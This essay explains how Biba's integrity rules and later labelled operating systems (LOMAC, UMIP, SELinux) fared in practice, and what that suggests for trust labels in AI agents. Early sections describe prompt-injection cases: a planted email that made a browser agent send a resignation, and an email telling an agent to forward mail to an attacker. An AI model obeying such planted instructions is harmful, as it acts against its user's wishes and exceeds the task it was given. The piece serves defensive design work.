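# Why strict integrity models broke down in practice, and what that predicts for trust labels in AI agents

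## Integrity labels, Biba's rules and agents that read untrusted data

An integrity label records how far users can trust data or a program to be free of an attacker's changes. Designers of military computers developed rules for these labels in the 1970s. Builders of AI agents (language models that can use other software to act for a user) have now adopted similar labels.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked a browser agent to draft an out-of-office reply. The inbox contained a planted message with an instruction to send the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. The agent came across the message while doing its job and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. The attack came from a model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses, but outsiders are trying the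 same thing. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Touil (2026), in *Microsoft*, reported that Microsoft's Defender product caught almost 10,000 such attempts by email in four weeks. That figure doesn't show how many attempts got past the filter or would have worked.

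A trust label is meant to keep the agent from acting on the planted email after reading it. Software around the agent marks the email as untrusted because it came from outside, and whatever the agent produces after reading it inherits the mark. When the agent then tries to send a letter, ordinary code checks for the mark and blocks the action, so nobody has to work out whether the email was malicious. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* states the policy as "untrusted data can never influence a consequential action", where a consequential action is a tool call with effects that matter, such as sending money or a message.

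### Subjects, objects and levels

The rules behind this come from Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for a US Air Force project to build a secure shared computer. Biba divided a computer system into subjects (active programs and processes) and objects (passive stores of data, such as files). A subject can observe or modify an object, or invoke another subject, which means asking it to do something. Running a file as a program counts as observing it, because the process reads its instructions from the file.

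Every subject or object x has an integrity level, written il(x). An object's level reflects how much damage sabotage of it could do. A subject's level reflects how far the people in charge trust its user, reduced to the least privilege the task needs. Biba named his sample levels after the secrecy grades (CONFIDENTIAL below SECRET below TOP SECRET), but used them to grade the harm from unauthorised modification instead of disclosure. A full level also includes a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control, so the order is only partial. For example, a SECRET logistics file and a SECRET budget file are not comparable.

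Biba used a database of interstate transport routes to show why the military needed integrity levels in addition to its secrecy levels. Many unimportant programs may want to read the database, while in a national emergency a few logistics programs depend on its being correct. Nearly every program must therefore be able to read it, but very few can be allowed to change it, and no single secrecy level can express both requirements.

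Biba also distinguished direct from indirect threats, comparing a direct threat to a knife attack and an indirect one to poisoned food. In a computer, a direct threat is an attacker's program overwriting a protected file. An indirect threat is a trusted program picking up bad data, such as the planted email, or a doctored subroutine, and then doing the damage itself.

### Strict integrity

Biba offered three mandatory policies (mandatory in the sense that users cannot switch them off) and recommended strict integrity, though with doubts about how many environments could live with it. Levels stay fixed, and three axioms govern access:

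1. A subject s may observe an object o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
2. A subject s may modify an object o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).
3. A subject s₁ may invoke a subject s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁).

Under Biba's strict integrity rules, a program may not read data less trusted than itself ("no read down"), so untrusted input cannot corrupt a trusted program. It may not write to data more trusted than itself ("no write up"), so it cannot tamper with that data directly. It also may not call a more trusted program, which keeps it from triggering a privileged program at the wrong moment.

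A transfer path is a sequence of objects o₁, o₂, …, oₙ₊₁ and subjects s₁, …, sₙ such that each sᵢ observes oᵢ and modifies oᵢ₊₁. Information travels this way in practice, as when one program reads a file and writes another, which a second program then reads. Together, the axioms imply the theorem that if such a path exists under strict integrity, then il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁).

The proof takes one link at a time. Because sᵢ observed oᵢ, the first axiom gives il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ). Because sᵢ modified oᵢ₊₁, the second gives il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ). Hence

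il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(sᵢ) ≤ il(oᵢ),

and since the order is transitive, the inequalities for all n links join into il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(o₁). Information can stay at its level or sink, but it cannot climb. Nothing in the argument depends on what the programs do with the data in between. They may be buggy or hostile, and there may be a thousand of them.

The guarantee is narrow, though, because it concerns only labels, which somebody outside the system has to assign. According to the MITRE report, the protection is only as good as that assignment. If an administrator gives a doctored library a high integrity level, every program can obey every axiom while the damage spreads. The policy also does little about accidents. A buggy program with a high level can corrupt any data it has the right to modify, and Biba left that problem to program verification. "Integrity" here means only that a system continues to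 behave as its creator intended, whether or not the intention was good.

The Bell-LaPadula model, slightly older rules for keeping military secrets, uses the same inequalities in reverse. A subject may observe only objects at or below its own secrecy level and may modify only objects at or above it. Secrets can therefore move only upward, while corruption under strict integrity can move only downward. This is why Millen (2011), in *Biba Model*, calls one policy the dual of the other.

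Millen notes that the strict integrity policy became known by Biba's name, but the other two policies matter just as much for agents. Under the low-water mark policy, a subject may read anything, but each read sets its level to the lower of its own and the object's, il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o)), and it may modify or invoke only what is at or below the new level. Under the ring policy, levels stay fixed and a subject may read anything, but it may not modify or invoke anything above its own level, and the program must check whatever it reads.

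Biba's three policies have different consequences for the email assistant if the assistant is a trusted subject, the inbox is an untrusted object, and only trusted subjects may send messages. Strict integrity keeps the assistant from opening the inbox. The low-water mark policy lets it open the inbox but then stops it from sending anything. The ring policy permits both, so security depends on whether the assistant can tell a genuine request from a trick.

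### The agent loop and prompt injection

How well an agent tells them apart depends on how it works. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design, the agent loop. It begins with a conversation history that holds the developer's instructions and the user's request. The application passes this history and a description of the available tools to the planner, the model that decides which tools to call. The planner returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a function name with its arguments, such as a call to read the top three emails. The planner cannot execute anything itself, so the application runs the call, appends the result to the history, and passes the history back to the planner. This repeats until the planner returns a final answer.

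At every step the application flattens the history into one string of text, so the developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model in the same form. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a language model only predicts the next token (the next fragment of text) and does not enforce a boundary between instructions and data. Prompt injection exploits this with text, placed in data the model reads, that causes the model to follow an attacker's wishes instead of the user's. Biba treated running a file as a kind of reading, but a language model can also carry out instructions in a text it was only meant to read.

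Developers train models to resist prompt injection. OpenAI feeds the attacks it discovers back into training, which in Biba's terms relies on the ring policy, since the agent may still read anything and training is meant to make it better at checking what it reads. But OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", and David C doubts that anyone will be able to prevent it as completely as programmers prevented SQL injection, an older attack on databases, by keeping commands and data apart. David C recommends safeguards outside the model and passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should fall to that party's. This is very nearly the low-water mark policy from 48 years earlier. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for protecting agents' stored memory, gives each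 derived piece of memory the lowest authority among its inputs and credits the rule to Biba.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. The user's request enters the history as trusted and the emails enter as untrusted. Since nobody can say precisely which parts of its input a model drew on, everything the planner returns after that also counts as untrusted. The policy permits a consequential tool call only if both the choice of tool and all of its arguments are trusted, so it blocks the forwarding. The simplest version of the policy also blocks sending the summary that the user asked for. Much of the design work on agents aims to allow legitimate actions like this one, for instance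 by withholding the emails from the planner and giving them to a quarantined model, which has no tools and only returns a value.

These labels have the same limits as Biba's. If an application marks an outsider's document as trusted, the labels won't stop an attack contained in it. Costa and colleagues also acknowledge that a planner can misinterpret its user's request even when all its input is trusted.

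### Which way up the order goes

Biba's 1977 report puts trusted data at the top of the ordering, while Costa and colleagues put it at the bottom, writing **T** ⊑ **U** (trusted below untrusted). *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) and other agent papers use the same order. The sign ⊑ is best read as "may flow to", so trusted data may flow into an untrusted place, but untrusted data may not flow into a trusted one. Biba's low-water mark takes the minimum of two levels, and these papers take the join, or least upper bound. Both rules label anything derived from a mixture of trusted and untrusted data as untrusted.

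Inverting the integrity order is convenient because one order and one check can then cover both secrecy and integrity. Data may flow from public to secret and from trusted to untrusted, and the inversion makes both directions count as "up". Trusted, public data is at the bottom of the combined order, and untrusted, secret data is at the top. Biba did the same thing near the end of the MITRE report, where a combined access level rises as secrecy goes up and integrity goes down.

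Not every agent paper orders its labels **T** ⊑ **U**. *APPA* (2026) writes suspicious < trusted, as Biba would have. Others don't use two ordered levels. For example, *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats an integrity label as the answer to "what sources influenced this data?", so combining two pieces of data means combining their sources. "Raising" a label, meaning making data more trusted, is a term that assumes Biba's ordering. In a paper that writes **T** ⊑ **U**, the same operation moves the label down the ordering.

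### Endorsement

The manager's summary seems to need its label raised, but none of Biba's three policies lets a subject do that. Deliberately relabelling untrusted data, or something derived from it, as trusted is called endorsement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) restricts endorsement to selected data and a defined purpose, so a delivery date taken from a stranger's email might be trusted for a calendar entry but not for a payment. A program, model or person with permission to endorse is called a trusted upgrader, and the user can be one. *PerMIT* (2026), another design for agent memory, lets values derived from untrusted data reach sensitive actions only after the user confirms, and classes that confirmation as an endorsement.

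Suppose one subject sₖ on a transfer path is allowed to read a low object and write a high one. Then the inequality il(oₖ₊₁) ≤ il(oₖ) fails at that link, and the transfer-path theorem's chain of inequalities no longer connects the start of the path to its end. The subjects before and after sₖ still obey the rules, but an attacker's text at the start may now reach a trusted object at the end. Whether it does depends entirely on what sₖ does with its input, which the proof did not have to consider. Any place where a label goes up is an endorsement point, even if the designers did not intend one there.

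In a 1970s operating system, sₖ would have been a short program that someone could read line by line. In an agent system, it may be a language model that reads an untrusted email and returns a summary, a name, or a yes or no. The agent papers disagree on whether to trust such a model. Costa and colleagues treat it as trusted, while *APPA* treats it as untrusted throughout, and *ClawMMU* lists data derived by an untrusted model among the cases that earlier labelled operating systems did not face. Those operating systems were also under pressure to raise the integrity level of useful data, and they came to rely on a few trusted programs to do it. Does an agent that summarises or extracts from untrusted data become the same kind of weak point, and what would it take to make its endorsements sound?

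## Why the no-read-down rule blocked ordinary work

Biba warned in the MITRE report that some environments might find strict integrity "too cumbersome for practical use", and he worked out alternatives for them.

His database of transport routes shows the difficulty. Suppose a county road office sends an untrusted message that a bridge has closed, and a trusted maintenance program keeps the trusted database current. Under strict integrity, the program may not read the message. Under the low-water mark policy, it may read the message, but doing so lowers its level, so it can no longer write to the database. Under the ring policy, it can read the message and still update the database, but if the message is forged, convoys will take the long way round unless the program catches the forgery.

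When a trusted program meets untrusted data, a designer can forbid the read, lower the program's integrity level, or trust the program to check the data. Forbidding the read keeps the database clean but out of date. If the program's level is lowered, it can read about the closure but can't write it to the database. Trusting the program to check gets the closure into the database, but the system loses the guarantee that made integrity labels attractive.

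Better engineering of the first two policies would not help, because Biba proved the transfer-path theorem for the low-water mark as well as for strict integrity. Under the low-water mark, a subject that has read oᵢ has a level no higher than il(oᵢ), and it may modify only objects at or below its own level, so again il(oᵢ₊₁) ≤ il(oᵢ). The theorem rules out any transfer from a low object to a high one, so any policy that satisfies it must block a message from the road office at some point before it reaches the database.

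Purdue University's lecture slides, *Access Control*, point out that the policies also differ in what they assume about programs. Strict integrity and the low-water mark both allow for the possibility that bad input will corrupt a program, while the ring policy assumes that the program handles any input correctly. All three still require some trust in the program, because it can write nonsense into a file without reading anything, whereas it cannot leak a secret it has never read.

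### Biba's ranking of the policies

Biba preferred strict integrity because it gave the greatest practical protection and because a simple rule that applies everywhere is the easiest to certify. Another advantage is that a program refused access to a file keeps its integrity level and can carry on with other work. The drawback was that a given program would be unable to read many objects.

The MITRE report applies the policy to Multics, the time-sharing system that the Air Force project was trying to secure. A process p may receive data over an input line only if the line's integrity level is at least p's own level, il(p). Multics also had a kind of mailbox in which each message had its own level, and p may take out a message m only if il(p) ≤ il(m). A trusted process therefore could not open mail from a less trusted one, and an email assistant that follows the same rule has the same problem.

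Combining the integrity rules with the secrecy rules further limits what a process can read. It may read an object only if the object is no more secret and no less trusted than the process. In the Multics directory tree, each file or directory had to be at least as secret as its parent directory and no more trusted. A process moving down the tree would therefore encounter files that were too secret for it to read, too untrusted, or both.

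A less obvious problem is that the rule on invoking other programs blocks ordinary calls between programs at different integrity levels. Biba treated a call in which the caller waits for an answer as two invocations, one in each direction. The third axiom then requires both il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁) and il(s₁) ≤ il(s₂), so the two levels must be equal. A low program cannot request a service from a high one at all. A high program can give a job to a low one, but the low one may not invoke it to return the result.

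High-integrity processes in an operating system constantly read low-integrity input. Lecture slides from UC Riverside note that many processes provide high-integrity services to others, and that Biba's rules don't allow such a process to read from a network socket unless it has been fully assured to upgrade the data it receives. The slides conclude of the approach as a whole that "integrity has not been realized in practice".

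Where strict integrity was impractical, Biba suggested the ring policy, under which programmers would check inputs by convention or with explicit tests at run time. Because nobody could guarantee checks made outside the system's protected core, he concluded that the policy offered no effective protection against indirect threats such as a tampered-with subroutine.

Even the ring policy might be too restrictive for some environments. Administrators there could drop separate integrity levels and let each program modify only objects at its own secrecy level, but this would not solve the problem of the routes database, which everyone must read and almost nobody may change. Where people were mostly well-behaved, administrators could settle for an audit version of the low-water mark. It records the lowest integrity level of any information that could have reached each object but blocks nothing,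 so administrators learn about corruption only after it happens.

### Self-revocation and label creep

Biba thought the enforced low-water mark protected a system about as well as strict integrity, but he left it out of this list of fallbacks. He wrote that in practice it has "rather disagreeable behavior".

A program might open a company's ledger, read a customer's order, and then try to save the ledger. The order is untrusted, so reading it lowers the program's level and the save fails. The save would have succeeded if the program had done it before reading the order. Whether the program works depends on the sequence of its reads and writes and on the labels of the data it receives, and the author of a general-purpose program cannot foresee either. Biba noted that a subject can inadvertently sabotage its own processing and cannot recover without a restart.

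Sze, Mital and Sekar (2014), in *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems*, call this the self-revocation problem, because the program's own read takes away its right to write. The same group adds that applications are not written to handle such failures. Most programs are written as if permission to write is settled once a file is open, so they have no sensible way to respond when it disappears halfway through a job, perhaps with the ledger half updated.

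The group still rightly considers demotion more usable than a flat prohibition. A program that reads untrusted data and writes only untrusted data runs normally under the low-water mark, whereas strict integrity would have blocked a trusted program's first read of that data. Demotion causes trouble only for programs that later need their original level, but the longer a program runs, the more likely it is to have lost that level.

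A small calculation shows how fast this happens. Suppose a process reads n inputs, and each is untrusted with probability p, independently of the others. The process keeps its level only if all n are trusted, and the probability of that is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If one input in twenty is untrusted (p = 0.05), a process has about a 60% chance of keeping its integrity level after 10 reads and about an 8% chance after 50. On average, demotion happens on the twentieth read. For the process to have a 90% chance of keeping its level through 50 reads, p would have to be about 0.002, or one untrusted input in 475.

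The formula assumes that untrusted inputs arrive independently, but they tend to cluster, as when one process handles all the outside mail and another handles none. Clustering lets more processes keep their level. In the extreme case, 5% of processes read only untrusted data, and the other 95% read only trusted data and never lose their level however long they run. A designer can therefore protect many processes by routing untrusted inputs to a few. However, the formula also assumes that untrusted inputs arrive by chance. An attacker who only wants to disable a process under the low-water mark needs to get it to read just one untrusted item.

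Demotion can also spread from programs to files. Biba considered a variant in which objects can be demoted too, so that when s modifies o, the new level of o is il′(o) = min(il(s), il(o)). The system no longer refuses any write. Instead, a program that has read one untrusted file passes the low label to every file it changes, and those files then demote the programs that read them, a process called label creep. No rule in the policy ever raises a level, and Biba expected careless programs to drag every subject and object down to the lowest level in use. He thought the variant unsuitable for a computer system, partly because it makes improper changes visible but does not prevent them.

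*Integrity Policies* (2009), a set of University of Illinois course slides, predicts that both versions will degrade quickly. If subjects' levels fall, soon no subject can access high-integrity objects, and if objects' levels fall, soon every object is at the lowest level. "Soon" is too strong for subjects, since a restarted process gets its old level back, but restarting the program that lowered a file's level doesn't restore the file's level.

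### Who decides the level?

All of this assumes that the labels are right. Karger, Austel and Toll wrote in *A New Mandatory Security Policy Combining Secrecy and Integrity* (2000), an IBM research report, that Biba's model had "received little practical use". They said this was because integrity levels were hard to assign and the model was a poor match for what people do.

Secrecy levels had not run into the first difficulty, because armed forces had been stamping documents and clearing people for decades before anyone wrote the rules down as mathematics. They already had offices, forms and habits for deciding what was SECRET. Biba's model, as Karger and colleagues observe, came from a mathematical analysis of the secrecy models, and there was no existing practice for deciding which programs deserved a high integrity level.

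To assign integrity levels to people, Biba proposed reusing the criteria for security clearances, because somebody trusted not to divulge information is unlikely to tamper with it maliciously. This is plausible for spies and saboteurs, but it has little bearing on a careless programmer and none on an outside program whose author has no clearance. For data, his criterion was the damage that sabotage could cause, which creates a subtler problem.

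According to slides from Purdue University, an object's integrity level can mean either the quality of the information in it or the importance of the object. The no-write-up rule depends on importance, because the most important data should have the fewest writers. But the no-read-down rule depends on quality, because a reader needs to know whether the data is sound. Biba's test, which asks how much damage sabotage could cause, measures importance. The message about the bridge is very important, since a false one could misroute a convoy, but its quality is unknown. A high label would lead every trusted program to treat it as sound, while a low label would keep all of them from reading it.

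The Purdue slides suggest that an object's quality should be at least as high as its importance. This is a sensible target for a database that somebody maintains, but the recipient of an outside message doesn't control its quality.

Karger and colleagues tried to solve the problem of assigning integrity levels to programs. They were designing an operating system for smart cards on which an airline, hotel chains and car-hire firms would each run software to award loyalty points. The card's issuer needed some basis for trusting one company's program more than another's. In their design, an independent laboratory would evaluate each program under an established scheme such as Europe's ITSEC, which awards grades from E1 to E6. The certifying body would sign the code together with its grade, and the card would use the grade as the program's integrity level.

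With this, an administrator at least knows where a level comes from. But the IBM report acknowledges that nobody can say how two programs compare if they passed evaluations under incompatible schemes. Evaluation also does little for data, because a laboratory can spend months on a program that will run unchanged for years, but it cannot evaluate each incoming order or email.

### Lipner's attempt to fit a business

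In *Non-Discretionary Controls for Commercial Applications* (1982), Steven Lipner, then at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, examined whether the military rules could work in a company. He judged that the secrecy rules had done reasonably well on military systems because people accepted the systems and could get useful work done without the controls interfering unduly.

The business requirements he started from sound modest. Users run existing production programs and do not write their own. Programmers work on a separate development system and get any real data they need through a special process. Moving a finished program into production also takes a special process, which the company controls and audits. Managers and auditors can see the state of the system and its logs.

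Lipner first tried to meet these requirements with secrecy labels alone, using two levels and five compartments. The University of Illinois slides call the result "too inflexible". For example, application developers cannot run a program to repair errors in the production database, because they have no access to production data. Lipner's second version therefore simplified the secrecy compartments and added Biba's strict integrity, with three integrity classes (low, operational and system, in rising order) and two integrity compartments. The main integrity labels were as follows.

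| Subject or object | Integrity class | Integrity compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | low | production |
| Application developers | low | development |
| System controllers | system | production, development |
| Production data | low | production |
| Production code | operational | production |
| Code under development and test data | low | development |
| Software tools | operational | development |
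| System programs | system | production, development |

One label is at or below another if its class is no higher and all its compartments are in the other label. An ordinary user can therefore run production code but cannot change it, because the code's class is higher. The same user cannot run the software tools, which lack the production compartment, and so cannot write programs. A developer can use the tools and edit code under development but cannot read production data. The repair job has its own role, with the same label as an ordinary user.

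The lattice meets most of the requirements, but it relies very little on the integrity classes to do so. Production data, presumably what the business most wants to protect, has to be in the lowest class because ordinary users log in at that class and their work is to change production data. A clerk can enter an order in the ledger without breaking any rule because the order and the ledger have the same label. The compartments keep developers away from the ledger, but the labels don't distinguish a legitimate entry from a forged one.

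Installing a new program causes more trouble because the code starts in the low class under development and has to move to the operational class for production. Young notes in *Foundations of Computer Security*, a lecture course at the University of Texas, that the rules of Bell and LaPadula and of Biba offer no obvious way to change an object's label. Lipner gave the system controllers a special right to do this, called "downgrade", a term from the secrecy side. Installation raises the code's integrity class, so every installation is an endorsement and the controllers are trusted upgraders. Strict integrity would not let them read the code they are installing, since they hold the system class and the code is in the low one.

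The lattice is also easy to get wrong. The University of Illinois slides give managers and auditors the low integrity class and no compartments, while Young gives them the low class and both compartments. The logs have the low class and no compartments. A reader's compartments must all appear in the object's label, so with Young's version the auditors could not read the logs. If this is a mistake, it is an easy one to make, because extra compartments let a person read more under the secrecy rules but less under the integrity rules. Young calls the model "acceptable but not entirely intuitive", which seems too favorable.

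Karger and colleagues thought Lipner's model was much closer to reality than Biba's but still quite complex. They knew of no effort to implement it, so it had apparently never been tested against Lipner's own standard of whether people could get useful work done.

### Turning outside input into trusted records

Many workplaces besides software departments would need something like the special right to install programs, because much ordinary work turns outside input into records that others rely on. A bank turns a deposit slip into a balance, a warehouse turns a supplier's invoice into a payment, and the road office's message becomes a closed bridge on the map. Each of these moves information from a low object to a high one unless the designer puts the input and the record at the same level, as in Lipner's lattice.

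Biba's model has no place for a program that vets low-integrity input. Karger and colleagues complain that it makes it difficult to describe applications designed "to specifically process low integrity data input and to rule on its appropriateness". Strict integrity blocks the read whether a program checks every field of an invoice or copies the invoice blindly. Karger and colleagues' own model gives a program that checks its input one integrity level for reading and a higher one for writing. David Clark and David Wilson built an integrity model around such programs.

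Biba argued in the conclusion of the MITRE report that programming difficulty is "often transient and disappears once protection policies become familiar to users", whereas a protection problem that people ignore becomes a breach. Some of the difficulties do fade with familiarity. Programmers can learn to save the ledger before they open the order, or to split a program so that only one half touches outside data.

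But 23 years later Karger and colleagues found that the model was still little used in practice, and in 2014 Sze and colleagues reported that mainstream operating systems had not adopted most advances in information flow control, because strict application can limit what a system does and how usable it is. Both papers propose something better, which gave Karger, Sze and their colleagues reason to dwell on the failures. Even so, their explanation is consistent with the theorem. Even a programmer who knows the rules perfectly cannot write a program that copies an untrusted order into a more trusted ledger, because the rules forbid that result by any method. Somebody has to exempt the program from the rules or do the copying by hand.

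## What deployed operating systems did instead

LOMAC, a security add-on for Linux that Timothy Fraser built at NAI Labs, used both solutions. Over the previous 25 years, researchers had shown that mandatory rules could work on Unix systems, but hardly anyone had adopted them. Fraser (2001), in *LOMAC*, thought this was probably because the rules broke existing software, gave administrators more work or disrupted people's habits. He wanted protection that would run on a standard Linux system without site-specific setup and that most users would never notice.

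### LOMAC and its trusted programs

LOMAC enforces a low-water mark policy with two integrity levels, high and low. The system's programs, libraries and configuration files are high, as are the processes that start when the machine boots. Users' files, downloads and network programs are low. A file's level depends only on its location and never changes, and 25 rules assign levels to the whole file system. A new process inherits its parent's level. If a high process reads a low file, LOMAC permanently demotes the process. Low processes may not modify high files or send signals to high processes.

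LOMAC treats the network as a low-integrity file, so a web server drops to low integrity as soon as it receives anything from outside, and nobody has to list the dangerous programs in advance. As Fraser points out, LOMAC cannot distinguish a program that has read bad data and still works properly from one that an attacker controls, so it demotes both.

Early prototypes ran into the self-revocation problem with an everyday command. *LWM* (Fraser, 2000), a message to a developers' mailing list, describes listing the running processes and sending the list to a program that displays text a page at a time. The listing program read some low-integrity data, dropped to low integrity, and could no longer write to the high-integrity pipe connecting the two programs, so no list appeared. Fraser solved this by treating all the programs in one command as a single subject and demoting them together.

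Demotion seldom bothered ordinary users, because the boundary between the two levels roughly followed one that Unix already had. Most high files belonged to root, the administrator's account, and other users could not change them anyway. An ordinary user's shell (the program that runs typed commands) went low as soon as it read the user's own settings at login, but the user lost almost nothing. Demotion did restrict root processes that read from the network, so an attacker who took over a web server running as root still could not replace system programs.

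Some programs could not work under these rules because their job was to carry information from low integrity levels to high ones. LOMAC keeps a short list of trusted programs that it never demotes, and Fraser discusses four of them.

Pump asks a server on the network for the machine's network settings and writes the answer into high configuration files. LOMAC was meant to stop outsiders from using the network to make local programs change those files, and Fraser concedes that this "essentially describes the purpose of pump". Without an exemption, pump would drop to low when it read the server's reply and then fail to save it. If pump is exempt, whoever answers the request decides what goes into a trusted file, including which server the machine uses to look up web addresses. A hostile server can therefore do damage without exploiting a bug in pump.

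Fraser exempted syslogd because it collects messages from other programs, many of them low-integrity, and adds them to the system log, which is high-integrity. He could have avoided the exemption by making the log low-integrity, but then an attacker who broke into a web server could have erased the evidence.

Sshd has to read from the network and then start a high-integrity shell, or administrators could not log in from another machine. The new shell stays high because it receives the administrator's typing from sshd through a high terminal device and never reads the network itself. The typing still came over the network, and the only reason to treat it as high is that sshd has checked who is logging in.

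Lup, a "trusted file upgrader", copies low-integrity files, such as downloaded software updates, into the high-integrity part of the system. It is a cut-down version of the ordinary copying program with extra logging and an exemption from demotion. Fraser writes that administrators use it "presumably after manually verifying" that the files are harmless. Lup doesn't check the files, so the reliability of the endorsement depends on the administrator's inspection.

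The exemption only prevents demotion. A trusted program that starts at the low level stays there, so an ordinary user can't run lup to overwrite a system file. But Fraser admits that LOMAC would not stop a compromised trusted program running at the high level from harming the high part of the system. Pump and sshd are obvious targets because they run at the high level and read from the network.

Fraser had no formal study of LOMAC's usability, only an anecdote. The chief scientist of NAI Labs ran LOMAC on his workstation until a serious bug forced him to turn it off in January 2001. Fraser fixed the bug, reinstalled LOMAC on the evening of 31 January and forgot to tell anyone. The chief scientist, a highly experienced user, didn't notice until Fraser happened to mention it 11 days later. He had used the machine only lightly, and one workstation is weak evidence about a busy server. Still,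 it is hard to imagine strict integrity going unnoticed for that long. The exemptions probably helped, since without them the system log would have stopped recording.

LOMAC also caused little trouble because it protected relatively little. It protects system files from a compromised server, but not users' documents, which are at the same low level as the server. An earlier version had a third, middle level for most users' files. Users then had to run separate text editors for middle-level and low-level files, and choose the right one each time. Fraser left the middle level out of the later version because he wanted LOMAC to stay largely invisible.

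### Smaller exemptions in UMIP

A trusted program in LOMAC keeps its level whatever it reads. *Usable Mandatory Integrity Protection for Operating Systems* (Li, Mao and Chen, 2007) describes UMIP, a similar Linux system that divides this exemption into three. A remote administration point, such as sshd, keeps its level when it receives network traffic but still drops if it reads a low-integrity file. A local service point keeps its level when it receives data from a low-integrity process on the same machine, and a file processing program keeps its level when it reads a low-integrity file.

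Other programs drop to low integrity as usual but keep particular permissions. For example, the file-transfer server can still read the protected password file because it has to check users' passwords. If an attacker takes over the server and starts a shell from it, the shell does not inherit that permission.

UMIP also separates a file's importance from the quality of its contents, which Biba's model combined in a single level. Li and colleagues infer importance from Unix permissions, so administrators don't have to label files. By default, low processes may not write to a file if its permissions don't let everyone write to it. A separate mark records whether a low process has written to the file under an exception.

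This is useful for the system log. UMIP does not exempt syslogd from demotion, so syslogd runs low, but it has permission to write to the log directory. UMIP marks any protected log that syslogd writes to as contaminated. Low programs without that permission still cannot tamper with the log, and a high program that reads it drops to low unless it is exempt. UMIP can therefore let untrusted messages into an important file without endorsing them, which LOMAC could not do.

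Only a high process can clear the contamination mark, and it has to use a special utility, because Li and colleagues wanted users to be aware that they might be raising a file's integrity. But their sample policy also lets low content become trusted without the utility. It lists the text editor vim and the display program cat as file processing programs, so that an administrator can look at a low file without losing the high level. Both programs can also write. If an administrator uses cat to append a downloaded file to a system configuration file, cat stays high. Under UMIP's rules, only low processes contaminate what they write, so the configuration file gets no mark and the downloaded text is now trusted.

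The sample policy has entries for 17 programs. Four of them can keep their level after reading untrusted data: sshd, vim, cat and yum, which installs software updates automatically. The other 13 only have extra permissions. For a few months, Li and colleagues used this policy on a server that provided web, file-sharing and other services to their research group.

In a security test of UMIP, a simulated attacker with a remote root shell on the machine tried to install two rootkits (tools that hide an intruder and keep a way in), steal the password file and alter a user's web pages. Both rootkits installed when UMIP was off, but UMIP blocked all these attempts when it was on. It slowed most benchmark operations by 5% or less.

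But all of these attacks began from a low shell, and none went through an exempt program. Li and colleagues accept that an attacker who exploits a bug in sshd can take over the system, but they argue that the risk is much smaller than before, because sshd is simpler than a web server and a firewall can limit who connects to it. This is a good argument for having few exemptions, but it doesn't show that the exempt programs deserve them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in UMIP "programs are viewed as blackboxes, and the trust on them is not justified".

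The UMIP paper describes work that inspects the source code of trusted programs as complementary to UMIP. In *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer built a largely automated system for checking how information flows between trusted and untrusted processes. They warn that an untrusted user's process may be able to change sshd's configuration through a scheduled script, so even a bug-free sshd could follow an attacker's settings.

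### Counting the conflicts in SELinux

SELinux, which also adds mandatory rules to Linux, uses a detailed list of permissions instead of two integrity levels. Every process and every file or other object has a type, and a policy lists what each type of process may do to each type of object. Administrators can write very precise rules this way, but it's hard to tell whether thousands of them together keep untrusted data away from trusted programs.

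Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang (2003), in *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy*, examined the policy that SELinux's developers offered as a starting point. It contained over 50,000 statements, which produced more than 100,000 assignments of permissions to types. They chose 12 types as a trusted core and treated all the others as untrusted. They then used their tool, Gokyo, to look for anything that an untrusted type could write and a trusted type could read. Every match was a place where the policy broke Biba's no-read-down rule.

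Jaeger and colleagues did not expect the policy to pass, because they considered Biba's own policy "too restrictive for convenient use for UNIX applications". They wanted to know whether the violations were few enough or similar enough for people to deal with them one by one.

The published table has 26 entries, some of which cover many programs. The researchers resolved them as follows.

| Decision | Entries |
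|---|---|
| Remove the untrusted program, or the object it shares, from the system | 10 |
| Add the program that does the writing to the trusted core | 7 |
| Change the types so that trusted and untrusted programs no longer share the object | 5 |
| Let the trusted program read the data, provided it can sanitise it | 4 |

Here, a program sanitises an input if it functions correctly whatever the input contains. Jaeger and colleagues allowed this because some violations of Biba's rule involve data that the receiving program can handle, such as requests from less trusted programs. Two of the five entries with changed types also needed some sanitising. In six cases Gokyo had classed the conflict as one to settle by denying access, as strict integrity would, but the researchers chose a different resolution each time.

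Trusting one more program can create new conflicts, because that program also reads data. Jaeger and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis and needed five rounds to classify every conflict. By then the trusted core had grown from 12 types to 30, and the researchers had excluded 25 others. About half of the 30 were administrative programs that people seldom run.

Syslogd and sshd both ended up in the core, as they had on LOMAC's trusted list, but the program that does pump's job did not. Gokyo flagged it as a candidate for trust because it conflicted with the core so often, but the researchers removed it, along with the mail server and the graphical desktop. That may be reasonable for the machine they were designing, which only ran a web server, but a laptop that moves between networks would need the program. Jaeger and colleagues acknowledged that somebody still had to confirm that a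 web server could work without the excluded programs.

Five sanitisation problems remained. The largest was network data, which reaches most of the trusted services in many forms, and the researchers expected it to take significant effort. They also had not shown that any of the trusted programs handled its input safely. For those inputs, the system's security depended on the programs handling them safely, as it does under Biba's ring policy. But an administrator now had a list of the programs and inputs to examine, which is an advantage over a system in which any program might be reading anything.

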